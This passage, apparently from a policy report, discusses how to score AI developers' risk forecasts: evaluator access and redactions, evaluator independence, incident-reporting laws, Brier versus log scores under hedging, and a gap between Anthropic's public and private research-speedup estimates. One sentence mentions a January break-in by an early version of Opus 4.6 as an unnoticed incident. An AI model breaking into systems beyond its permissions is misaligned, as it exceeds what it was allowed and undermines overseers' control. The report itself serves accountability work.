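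The first results show the value and limits of these rights. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In November, METR had to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something important to the conclusions of its study of AI research at the company. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

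That may be enough for scoring. An evaluator can resolve a forecast by publishing only "yes" or "no" and how sure it is of the answer, which reveals much less than the underlying records. Developers could agree in advance never to redact that answer.

An evaluator that depends on a company for access may be reluctant to give it a bad grade. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Jackson and colleagues suggest assigning evaluators at random, and their workshop warned against letting one organisation both assist a developer and audit it. If those roles had to be separate, METR might have to choose between advising Anthropic on its risk reports and judging its forecasts. Repeatable tests would let a second evaluator check the first one's results. Irene Solaiman,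 the lead author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2 and now head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that such tests and expertise matter as well as access.

Incident reports required by new laws could supply other outcomes for scoring forecasts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers could name these reports as the evidence that will settle a forecast, if the judge can read them or the state confirms whether it received one.

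Deadlines don't help with incidents that a company hasn't noticed, such as the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, so a judge should be able to reopen a question later. Scoring could also discourage companies from searching for incidents, because a company that has predicted few looks better if it doesn't find more. Regular searches by outsiders would reduce that temptation. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and auditors could include such searches.

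### Would developers hedge?

Developers may start to hedge once somebody grades their forecasts. The Brier and log scores reward honesty on average, but the penalty for a slightly dishonest forecast can be very small, and a company also cares about its customers, investors and lawyers.

A developer that believes the risk is 5% might publish 1% to reassure people. Its expected Brier score would rise from 0.0475 to 0.0491, only about 3% worse. Its expected log score would rise from 0.199 to 0.240, about 21% worse. The log score is therefore the better choice for questions about disasters, although neither penalty is likely to outweigh the profit from releasing a popular model.

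Hedging in the other direction is easier to detect if there are enough questions. A developer that says 15% whenever it believes 5% will see about five events in 100 such questions instead of the 15 it forecast, and anyone checking its calibration will notice. For rare catastrophes, there will never be enough questions for this check.

The most direct remedy is to compare a company's published forecast with its internal one. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested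 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement wasn't false, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold. Outsiders learned this only because METR had read both versions. If developers had to publish the same probabilities their executives see when approving a release, an embedded evaluator could confirm that the numbers matched without revealing anything else in the documents.
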